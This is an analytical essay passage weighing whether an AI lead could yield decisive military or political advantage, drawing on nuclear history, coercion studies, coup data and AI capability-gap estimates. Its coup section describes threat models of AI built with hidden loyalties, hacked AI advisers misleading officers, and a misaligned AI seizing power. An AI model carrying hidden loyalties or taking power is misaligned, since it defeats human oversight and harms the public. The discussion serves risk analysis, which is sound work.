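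The United States therefore lacked both the means and the will during the monopoly, and the evidence from those years can't separate their effects. By 1952, however, the official US stockpile had reached 841 weapons, while the Soviet Union had a few dozen bombs and no good way of delivering them to American cities. President Eisenhower still rejected preventive war, telling reporters in 1954 that it was "an impossibility today". His refusal suggests that Truman would have lacked the will even with a large arsenal.

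The American nuclear monopoly does not show that a monopoly on a new weapon can never be decisive. If the United States mainly lacked the means to exploit its monopoly, the problem was that a scientific breakthrough is far from a usable arsenal, and an AI leader with robot factories might build one much faster. If it mainly lacked the will, the outcome reflected Truman, Eisenhower and a country tired of war, and a different government might behave differently.

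A leader may also misjudge how long it has to decide. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in 1953. The Soviets tested it in August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces, but according to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they had seen more evidence.

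### How often do nuclear threats work?

The monopoly is a single case, so political scientists have looked for patterns in later crises. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 "compellent threats" made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand, backed by a threat of force, that another state change something. The chapter counts a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

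Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and threats by other states 32 per cent. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflicts, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Larger arsenals didn't help either. North Korea held the crew of an American spy ship for most of 1968, and Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982 when Britain threatened it.

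They argue that this is because a nuclear bomb can destroy a city but can't capture it intact, and using one over a disputed island or a ship's crew would harm the country that used it far more than winning the dispute would help. This explanation may not apply to AI. Drones and cyberattacks can be precise and limited, so a threat to use them over a minor dispute would be easier to believe.

Some of the threats counted as failures also led to successful wars. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and the Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001, and in both cases the United States then won quickly on the battlefield. The success rates measure how often states give in without a fight, not how often the stronger state gets what it wants.

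Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a different dataset of crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that nuclear states were more likely to win crises against non-nuclear opponents, and that these crises were shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. Nuclear states did worse against other nuclear states.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each dataset counts. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in Beardsley and Asal's dataset contain no coercive threat. For example, it records a rescue of hostages in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other. Beardsley and Asal may be right that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises, but their data can't show that nuclear threats are the reason.

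In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked only for cases where a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons. They found such threats in about 6 per cent of Beardsley and Asal's cases.

| Study | Cases | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 threats of force, 1918–2001 | Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, others 32% |
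| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairings in 36 crises involving a nuclear state | Nuclear states more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats since 1945 | 3 plausible successes |

The three successes were against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba in 1962, and China, which returned to border talks in 1969 after Soviet hints of a nuclear strike. With only ten cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent.

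Even in the Cuban missile crisis, American success was partial. Although the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* that leaders in such crises found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst.

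A low success rate can also hide real power, because strong states may ask for more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives an invented example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and both succeed half the time. Strong states then gain 45 per cent on average and weak ones only 15. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear states made a smaller share of their demands over territory or leadership than non-nuclear states did, 51 per cent against 72. This partly answers the objection, but the figures show what the demands were about, not how much of the disputed thing each state wanted.

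Downes and Glaser argue that states usually know about a rival's weapons before a crisis begins, and those that are unwilling to face them back down early. The states that remain are determined, so threats against them often fail. Japan could not back down early in 1945 because it did not know that the bomb existed. A government that secretly developed a new AI weapon might likewise get one concession from a surprised opponent, but its other rivals would then know what to expect.

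### How a second strike works

Once both sides have nuclear weapons, an attacker has to worry about any enemy weapons it fails to destroy. Nuclear states protect their ability to strike back by spreading weapons among submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and underground silos, so that no single method of attack can reach them all. They don't need to match the attacker's arsenal, because a handful of surviving warheads could kill millions of people.

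An attacker has to be close to perfect to stop every warhead. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, each on its own missile, and the attacker destroys some before launch and tries to shoot down the rest in flight. If each warhead has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed before launch, independently of the others, the chance that none survives to be launched is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent.

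| Destroyed before launch | Survivors shot down | Chance that no warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | Almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 13% |
| 99% | None | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

On the table's figures, an attacker with only one excellent system would still probably lose a city. But finding weapons and shooting them down multiply each other's effect, so a state that became very good at both could bring the risk fairly low. Aschenbrenner's combination of better tracking and mass-produced interceptors is therefore more serious than either would be alone.

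The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. If the attacker's sensors cannot detect one type of submarine, they will miss every submarine of that type. An attacker could calculate a 98 per cent chance of success and still leave twenty warheads intact because of a flaw it did not know about.

### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

James Fearon builds on this problem in his chapter for Perry World House, arguing that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting risk, so a weak state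 that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival. That country would need either a first strike that disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely, for reasons that apply even to superintelligence.

A first strike would depend on thousands of sensors, weapons and people working together on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse it in full against a real enemy, so the attacker would have to rely on simulations. A more intelligent planner, whether human or AI, can build a better simulation but would still lack the data to check whether the simulated odds were right.

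The defender can also make itself unpredictable. If a commander privately tosses a coin to decide where to send a launcher, no amount of intelligence will let the attacker predict the result, and the attacker would have to see where the launcher went.

Fearon's other main argument is that a frightened state has many countermeasures, most of which need no advanced AI. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send orders using printed random codes. It could add decoys, or keep missile submarines in large inland lakes where enemy vessels can't follow. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's country ahead of time. Fearon notes that governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences could not stop.

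Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or generals. But he objects to debates in which one side can assume AI has any power at all, because no policy could protect against every imaginable threat.

Fearon's argument is strongest against a leader that wants to be certain. It is less convincing about timing, because digging shelters, building decoys and retraining crews take years. He concedes that such delays could matter for conventional forces. A state that discovered that its submarines could be detected might still have no remedy three months later. His argument also depends on "well-postured" forces, which not every nuclear state has. North Korea's small arsenal would be much easier to find and destroy than Russia's.

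Some countermeasures that could preserve deterrence would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a government afraid of losing its leaders to drones might let more officers launch nuclear weapons, or build a "dead hand" system that fires them automatically.

### Are nuclear forces already becoming easier to destroy?

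Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long argued that second-strike forces are less secure than most people think. In 2006 they wrote that the United States could soon destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, if it could not do so already. Russia had far fewer missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, its early-warning system had gaps, and its submarines rarely left port. They later argued that accurate warheads had made silos much more vulnerable, and that satellites and drones were making mobile launchers easier to find.

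Some historical evidence supports them. During the Cold War the American navy tracked Soviet missile submarines far more successfully than the public knew. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green have used such evidence to argue that American planners saw value in trying to threaten the Soviet second strike. The navy tracked those submarines with 1970s computers, so it would be rash to assume that advanced AI could not do better.

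But if Lieber and Press were right about 2006, the United States was close to being able to disarm its main nuclear rival, and it got little visible benefit. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, and meanwhile it built new submarines and mobile missiles. American leaders may have doubted the calculations, or they may not have wanted to kill millions of Russians. It is also unclear whether the United States had the means and the will to exploit its nuclear monopoly in 1945–49.

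Lieber and Press did not recommend a first strike. Preble and Ruiz describe Lieber and Press's 2006 article as an observation, and note the pair's warning that a rival afraid of losing its weapons might act rashly. By 2020 Lieber and Press were arguing more openly that keeping a nuclear advantage served American interests. Preble and Ruiz reply that superiority invites countermeasures and arms races, and that a state needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate.

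Aschenbrenner expects AI to go much further than anything Lieber and Press described. In *Situational Awareness* he also raises the possibility of new technology that could remotely switch off every nuclear weapon, though he doesn't say how it might work. His real-world example of missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles, more than half of which were in fact slow drones. Even if that figure is right, about three got through, and nobody would call a defence that let through three nuclear warheads a success.

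### What better sensors cannot find

A disarming strike depends above all on finding the weapons. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will not solve this problem, because it is hard to combine the signals from many sensors into one picture, a task called "sensor fusion". If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the two sets of signals. A third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion. Computers have fast methods for matching signals from two sensors, but for three or more, no known method is fast in every case. According to Fearon, Geist thinks the problem may be intractable even for quantum computers.

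This argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for tanks, because finding most of an enemy's nuclear weapons is not enough. A defender can also add decoys to create hard cases.

It still doesn't prove that weapons will stay hidden. A country may have only a few missile submarines at sea, and matching signals from so few objects doesn't take an enormous amount of computation. Getting a usable signal is harder. Goldstein and Salib point out that churning seawater limits how far a submarine's engine noise can travel before it becomes unusable. AI can extract more from a faint signal and might help design better sensors, but neither helps if the signal doesn't reach the sensors.

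AI would also help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that could imitate a submarine's signature, and fake images that a defender could insert into an enemy's satellite feed. It expects any lead to be brief and hard to measure. For several months, a leader might be able to disarm its rival without being sure that it could, and the rival might fear an attack that the leader had no intention of making.

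Geist and the Institute both think the effect of so much deception is unclear. States may hold back from a first strike if they doubt it would work, but they may also build more weapons, or fire early in a crisis, if they doubt their own would survive an attack. Fearon considers this mutual fear more dangerous than a planned surprise attack.

### What nuclear weapons would not protect

A secure second strike protects a country's survival but little else. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Ukraine would not have been believable. Non-nuclear states also often fight nuclear ones. Avey counts 16 such wars from 1945 to 2010, compared with 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons.

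Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it might no longer be able to police the world but could still defend its own territory. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize land that its nuclear rival does not consider vital. A leading state with much better conventional forces could defeat countries without nuclear weapons one after another, and each victory would leave its nuclear rivals with fewer allies and less trade. Those rivals would have to decide when their losses justified a nuclear war.

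## When is power seized in days?

Power changes hands in days mostly when the people who could stop a takeover decide not to fight. About half of all attempted coups succeed, usually within hours or a few days. States have also taken many small pieces of land almost overnight. The governments of Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024 each fell in under two weeks once their soldiers stopped resisting. Quick, lasting victories look far more common if we include such cases than if we count only wars. But each of these victories decided who controlled only one country or one piece of land.

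### How often coups succeed

The standard count of coups is Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

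Coup attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since. The success rate peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then fell until the turn of the century. From 2003 to 2010 plotters succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise could be chance, but later attempts in Africa have also mostly succeeded. In December 2025 allAfrica counted 11 successful military takeovers on the continent since 2020 and five failures.

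These rates leave out plots that were never attempted. Powell and Thyne rejected 167 events from earlier lists, mostly plots and rumours, because nobody had openly challenged the ruler. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 36 per cent. The Cline Center's larger *Coup d'État Project* dataset includes conspiracies, and 472 of its 1,161 events (41 per cent) were successful coups. Governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse for arrests, but many real plots never come to light, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

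A success rate of one half isn't a sensible estimate for every country either. According to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses Powell and Thyne's data, Bolivia had 23 coups between 1950 and 1984, while South Africa has had none since 1950. Only 12 of the 457 attempts were in Europe, and four of those succeeded. Plotters tend to act where they have a reasonable chance, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a country where soldiers have never attempted a coup.

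### Why officers join the side they expect to win

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Few officers want to fight their own army, and being on the losing side can mean prison or death, so officers try to work out who will win.

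Suppose, for example, that an officer would suffer a loss of 10 by ending up on the losing side of a coup, and values staying loyal to the government at 2. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining has an expected loss of 10(1 − p) and staying loyal has an expected loss of 10p − 2. Joining is therefore better when p is above 60 per cent. This means a coup that every officer dislikes can succeed if enough of them believe it will.

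Coup plotters try to bluff senior officers into thinking most of the army has already changed sides. A review of Singh's book in Australian Outlook calls this "making a fact". The AI researcher Tom Davidson described some of the methods on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have won, or gather the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as support. High-ranking plotters succeed more often, perhaps because other officers find their claims easier to believe.

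The same process can save a government. In February 1981 Spanish officers held parliament at gunpoint, but King Juan Carlos went on television that night to oppose them, and they surrendered the next day. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, then gave up when parts of the army would not act against the crowds in Moscow.

A very small force can be enough to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites successful coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by ten in Ghana in 1981. Its third example, a coup by 150 soldiers in Gabon, is a poor one because it counts as a failure under Powell and Thyne's rule. French troops flew in and put the president back in office within about two days.

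Foreign troops are much harder to bluff, because they won't be ruled by whichever local faction wins. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had taken over, but the attempt failed after regional forces and Nigeria's air force intervened, ADF Magazine reports.

Holding power for a week is also a much weaker test of success than holding it for five years. A coup often removes a ruler for good without giving the new one a secure hold on power. The officer who seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 lost it to another coup that September, and Syria had three coups in 1949. But Jerry Rawlings, who led the 1981 coup in Ghana, stayed in power for 19 years.

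### Small pieces of land

A fait accompli is a sudden, limited seizure that leaves the victim to accept it or escalate. The Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* explains the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between taking what you want by brute force and coercion, which means threatening harm until the other side hands it over. A fait accompli uses some force, but depends on the victim deciding that the loss isn't worth a war.

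According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the political scientist Dan Altman has collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and tried to occupy large areas, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. According to War on the Rocks, Altman found that these small seizures were more successful than threats at winning territory. Most involved small islands, rugged land with few inhabitants, or covert infiltration.

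Some well-known cases show both outcomes.

| Attacker and year | What it seized | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1971 | Three small islands in the Persian Gulf | Iran kept them |
| China, 1974 | The western Paracel Islands, from South Vietnam | China kept them |
| Argentina, 1982 | The Falkland Islands | Britain retook them ten weeks later |
| Pakistan, 1999 | Mountain posts near Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir | India retook most of them within about three months |
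| Morocco, 2002 | Perejil, an uninhabited islet that Spain also claims | Spanish commandos removed the Moroccans after a week |
| Russia, 2014 | Crimea, from Ukraine | Russia kept it |

Crimea, with about two million people, was unusually large for a territory seized so quickly. Russia took it in about three weeks with hardly any fighting, because the new government in Kyiv was in disarray and its troops in Crimea had no clear orders to resist.

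Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that states make these seizures more often to be seen taking land than for its resources or ethnic ties, which are rarely the reason. Ambitious officers may also gain from a bold operation even if their country doesn't. If a state seizes land to be seen doing so, the victim may also care more about its reputation than about the land, and the attacker can easily misjudge the victim's response. Altman attributes many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated seizures. In slides for the research firm NSI (2018), he wrote that a miscalculated Russian or Chinese fait accompli was probably the most likely route to war with either country.

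Altman's preferred deterrent is often a "tripwire", a force too small to stop an attack but whose soldiers' deaths would make retaliation likely, like the American garrison in West Berlin. AI might weaken such deterrents. Replacing such a garrison with drones would save lives, but an attacker might reasonably expect destroying drones to provoke less anger than killing soldiers.

### Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024

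The Taliban captured their first provincial capital of the 2021 campaign on 6 August and entered Kabul nine days later. On paper, the Afghan government had an air force and about 300,000 soldiers and police, several times the Taliban's numbers. On 11 August, American officials still told reporters that Kabul might hold out for 30 to 90 days.

Many Afghan units had fought hard for years, but the American withdrawal took away their air support and the contractors who maintained their aircraft. Some soldiers had gone months without pay. The Taliban offered local commanders and elders safe passage if they surrendered, and each surrender made the next commander less willing to die for a government that seemed finished. President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, and the army stopped fighting.

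Syria's government fell in much the same way. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked on 27 November 2024, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December. Bashar al-Assad's regime had survived more than 13 years of civil war with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024, Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Assad's poorly paid conscripts abandoned their posts, and some left their uniforms in the street.

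Whether these victories were quick depends on when we start counting. Syria's final offensive lasted 11 days, but the war had begun in 2011. In Afghanistan, the last phase took nine days, but the Taliban's whole summer offensive took about 106, and their war against the American-backed government lasted almost 20 years. If we count from the first attack, neither victory was quick. They are better evidence that a worn-down government can collapse without warning than that an attacker can beat a strong one in two weeks.

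Advanced technology played only a small part. The rebels in Syria used drones effectively, but the Taliban had much worse equipment than the army that surrendered to them. Both governments' loss of foreign support mattered more.

### Winning without destroying the enemy's forces

In all these cases, most of the forces that could have reversed the result survived. The Afghan army still had most of its weapons when it gave up, and Britain could have accepted the loss of the Falklands with its whole fleet intact. Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor worked partly this way too, because officials kept obeying the emperor's orders, which now served the Spaniards.

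This supports Kokotajlo's argument that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society, but only when its opponents would rather give in than fight. Russia's plan for Ukraine in 2022 relied on the kind of collapse that later happened in Syria. On the second evening of the invasion, President Zelensky filmed himself with his senior ministers and advisers in the centre of Kyiv, showing Ukrainian officers and officials that their government was still there.

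Seizing a ruler quickly also does not always bring down the government. The United States seized Venezuela's president in a matter of hours in January 2026, but the rest of his government stayed in place.

AI could help an attacker convince people that resistance was hopeless, for example by faking a general's voice or flooding an army's networks with false reports of surrender. But forgeries become less useful once officers expect them. If nobody trusted broadcasts any more, plotters would find it harder to convince people they had won, though a threatened government would also find it harder to prove it was still in charge.

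### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's report describes a more radical change. Plotters now need people to carry out their orders, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace them. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. They identify three dangers:

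- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them.
- Developers could build AI that secretly serves one person and passes this hidden loyalty on to the systems it helps to design.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

The report gives four ways to turn these dangers into military force. A head of state could order loyal military robots to carry out a coup. A developer could use a secret loyalty to do the same. Someone with far better hacking tools could take over the robots. A company or an official could also build a private robot army.

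Davidson told Filan that plotters might need to control only 10 per cent of the robots if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The report also describes a scenario in which officers all rely on one AI adviser. Plotters who hacked it could tell every officer at once that the coup had already succeeded, which would be much more effective than seizing the radio station.

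The best reason to think that past coups understate the risk from AI is that robots won't be loyal to the constitution unless someone builds that loyalty in. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Leaders in democracies have more often gained control by slowly removing the checks on their power, which took years in Venezuela. An automated army could let such a leader remove the remaining checks in a day.

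Robots trained to refuse illegal orders might be harder to recruit for a coup than human officers, since they would have no career or family to protect and no reason to join the likely winner. Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to obey the law, but warn that plotters could search for loopholes and that governments may not trust machines to decide which orders are illegal. They also want armies to buy AI from several developers and to ensure no one person commands enough robots for a coup. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Anthropic's models in 2026 suggests that buying from several developers will take deliberate effort.

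The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. One reply under *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that introduced the report, notes that such a coup attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotter couldn't easily use other people to supervise the AI, because most of them would oppose the coup. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it wouldn't make everyone else much safer.

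The private army is the least convincing of the four routes. In the report's example, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and robots on a huge scale before the government tries to break it up. A government would almost certainly notice, and it could inspect the factories or cut off their electricity long before they produced an army. The route through a head of state is more worrying because the robots would be deployed legally, and the law might already require them to obey the head of state.

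### Could a coup lead to world domination?

Most of these seizures were quick, and many were lasting, but none had wide scope.

| Cases | Quick? | Decisive? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | Nearly always | Often for the old ruler's removal, less often for the new ruler's hold on power | One government |
| Faits accomplis | Usually | Often, if the victim does not fight back | Usually an island, a few mountain posts or a border area |
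| Afghanistan, 2021 | Only the final collapse | Yes, the Taliban still ruled five years later | One country |
| Syria, 2024 | Only the final offensive | Too early to say until December 2029 | One country |

The LessWrong post suggests that the best strategy for ruling the world might be to stage a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and expand from there. A coup would give a small group a state's army, factories and legal authority, which an AI company would otherwise struggle to acquire. But it would not make that state any stronger relative to China or Russia, and might weaken it if allies broke away or skilled people left.

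Foreign armies would also have less reason to give in. An officer who backs the losing side in a coup may have nowhere to go, but a foreign government keeps its territory, soldiers and perhaps nuclear weapons whoever rules in Washington. Some weak states might submit to an obvious winner, but the rest would have had warning.

Napoleon is a rough precedent. He took control of France, one of the strongest powers in Europe, in a two-day coup in November 1799. The coup made his conquests possible, though they took more than a decade of war. By 1812 he dominated most of the continent, but rival powers kept forming coalitions against him, and in 1814 they forced him to abdicate.

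A reply to the LessWrong post argues that AI able to carry out a coup would already be very powerful, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race too, though it accepts that this doesn't work if the race is very close. The argument that a coup could lead to world domination therefore depends on the size of the AI lead. The coup adds little beyond a ruler who may be more willing to use that lead.

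Such a ruler might not need to attack anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. It argues that growth might keep speeding up after AGI, in which case a constant lead in time would produce a widening gap in wealth. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one a year ahead. If both grow by 30 per cent every year, the leader's economy stays 1.3 times as large as the other's. But if the growth rate starts at 30 per cent and doubles each year, the leader's economy is 1.3 times as large at first, then 1.6, 2.2 and 3.4 times as large over the next three years.

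The post deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from outgrowing them. A comment on its LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Those are large exceptions, because rival governments could watch the leader's economy pull ahead and would have months or years to organise against it, unlike officers deciding overnight whether to join a coup.

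## How large is an AI lead, and would it last?

On public tests, the best AI models that anyone can download are about three to seven months behind the best ones that companies sell access to. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows how far apart the strongest American and Chinese systems are. A three-month lead could amount to decades of technological progress only if research ran about a hundred times faster than usual. The best outside estimate so far is that AI progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in speed.

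### What the measured gaps compare

Most estimates compare "open-weight" models, whose files anyone can download and run, with "closed" models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people often take the gap between them as a measure of how far China trails the United States.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's files on 4 November, but it grew because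 a month passed without a better open-weight model. A single reading can therefore mislead by a month or more. The research group Epoch AI gives a steadier figure, with the gap on its own index averaging four months since January 2026.

The gap looks larger in cybersecurity, which matters more for any plan to disable a rival's forces by hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, bases that estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had put the previous version four months behind closed models on narrow hacking tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. A military operation would be more like the longer attacks, so the seven-month figure is probably more relevant.

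The size of the measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

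### The gap between unreleased systems

These figures measure the lag in the models that companies choose to publish. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, but that does not mean American AI is six months behind. A Chinese company or government might similarly have a better model that it has not released.

American companies certainly have more capable AI internally than they offer the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's recent progress looks faster once its unreleased models are included. The companies can also run their models on far more computing power than an ordinary customer can buy.

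The hidden gap equals the public gap plus the time American companies hold their best models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the public gap is three months, and American companies wait four months while Chinese companies wait one, the hidden gap is six months. If Chinese companies wait longer than American ones, the hidden gap is less than three months.

There seems to be no public estimate of this hidden gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind American ones, but does not measure what either side has in secret.

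If a company wanted power for itself, its nearest rivals would be other American companies. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google was closer to them than it had been since February. A company may lead its domestic competitors by only weeks, even if all of them are months ahead of China.

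### How much has AI sped up AI research?

In the autumn of 2026 a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

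Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

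Doubling the speed of AI progress takes much more than doubling how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements that make it go further. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for the overall speed of progress to double.

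Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress. Making software progress two to three times faster would therefore take about four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour would have to increase tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to that estimate, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

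A company could truthfully say that its researchers work ten times faster while its models improve only twice as fast, so forecasts of an AI lead need to distinguish between the two rates.

### Turning months into years

A gap in time becomes a technological lead through a simple calculation:

technological lead in ordinary years = time gap × speed-up in research

An ordinary year here means the progress people would make in a year without AI's help. If research runs at ten times its usual speed, a country three months ahead of its rival leads by 2.5 ordinary years of progress.

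| Time gap | Lead at twice the usual speed | Lead at ten times | Lead at 100 times | Speed-up needed for a lead of 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 25 years | 80 to 120 times |
| 7 months | 1.2 years | 5.8 years | 58 years | 34 to 51 times |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years | 20 to 30 times |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 200 years | 10 to 15 times |

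The last column uses the lead that Aschenbrenner credits for the coalition's victory in the Gulf War, where the best tanks on each side were only about twelve years apart. A three-month lead would equal that gap if technology advanced at 48 times its usual speed.

The formula assumes that the rival follows the same path as the leader and speeds up when it reaches the same point. If the rival stayed at the ordinary pace, a leader working ten times faster would extend its lead by nine years of ordinary progress each year. If the rival could copy the leader's discoveries, the lead would be smaller than the table shows.

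The speed-up also has to last for the whole gap. If a leader is three months ahead and has worked at ten times the usual speed for two of those months and at 100 times for the last one, its lead is about ten years. It would be 25 years if the leader had worked at 100 times the usual speed for all three months.

The least certain part of the calculation is the assumption that all technology speeds up together. METR measured progress in AI on well-specified tasks. Nobody has shown that sensors, missiles or factories are also improving twice as fast, so the right multiplier for military technology today may be barely above one.

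### Could research run a hundred times faster?

Many experts think a tenfold speed-up in technological progress is plausible. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade implies the same rate. But at that rate, a three-month lead amounts to only two and a half years of progress at today's pace, which is a fairly ordinary difference between two modern armies.

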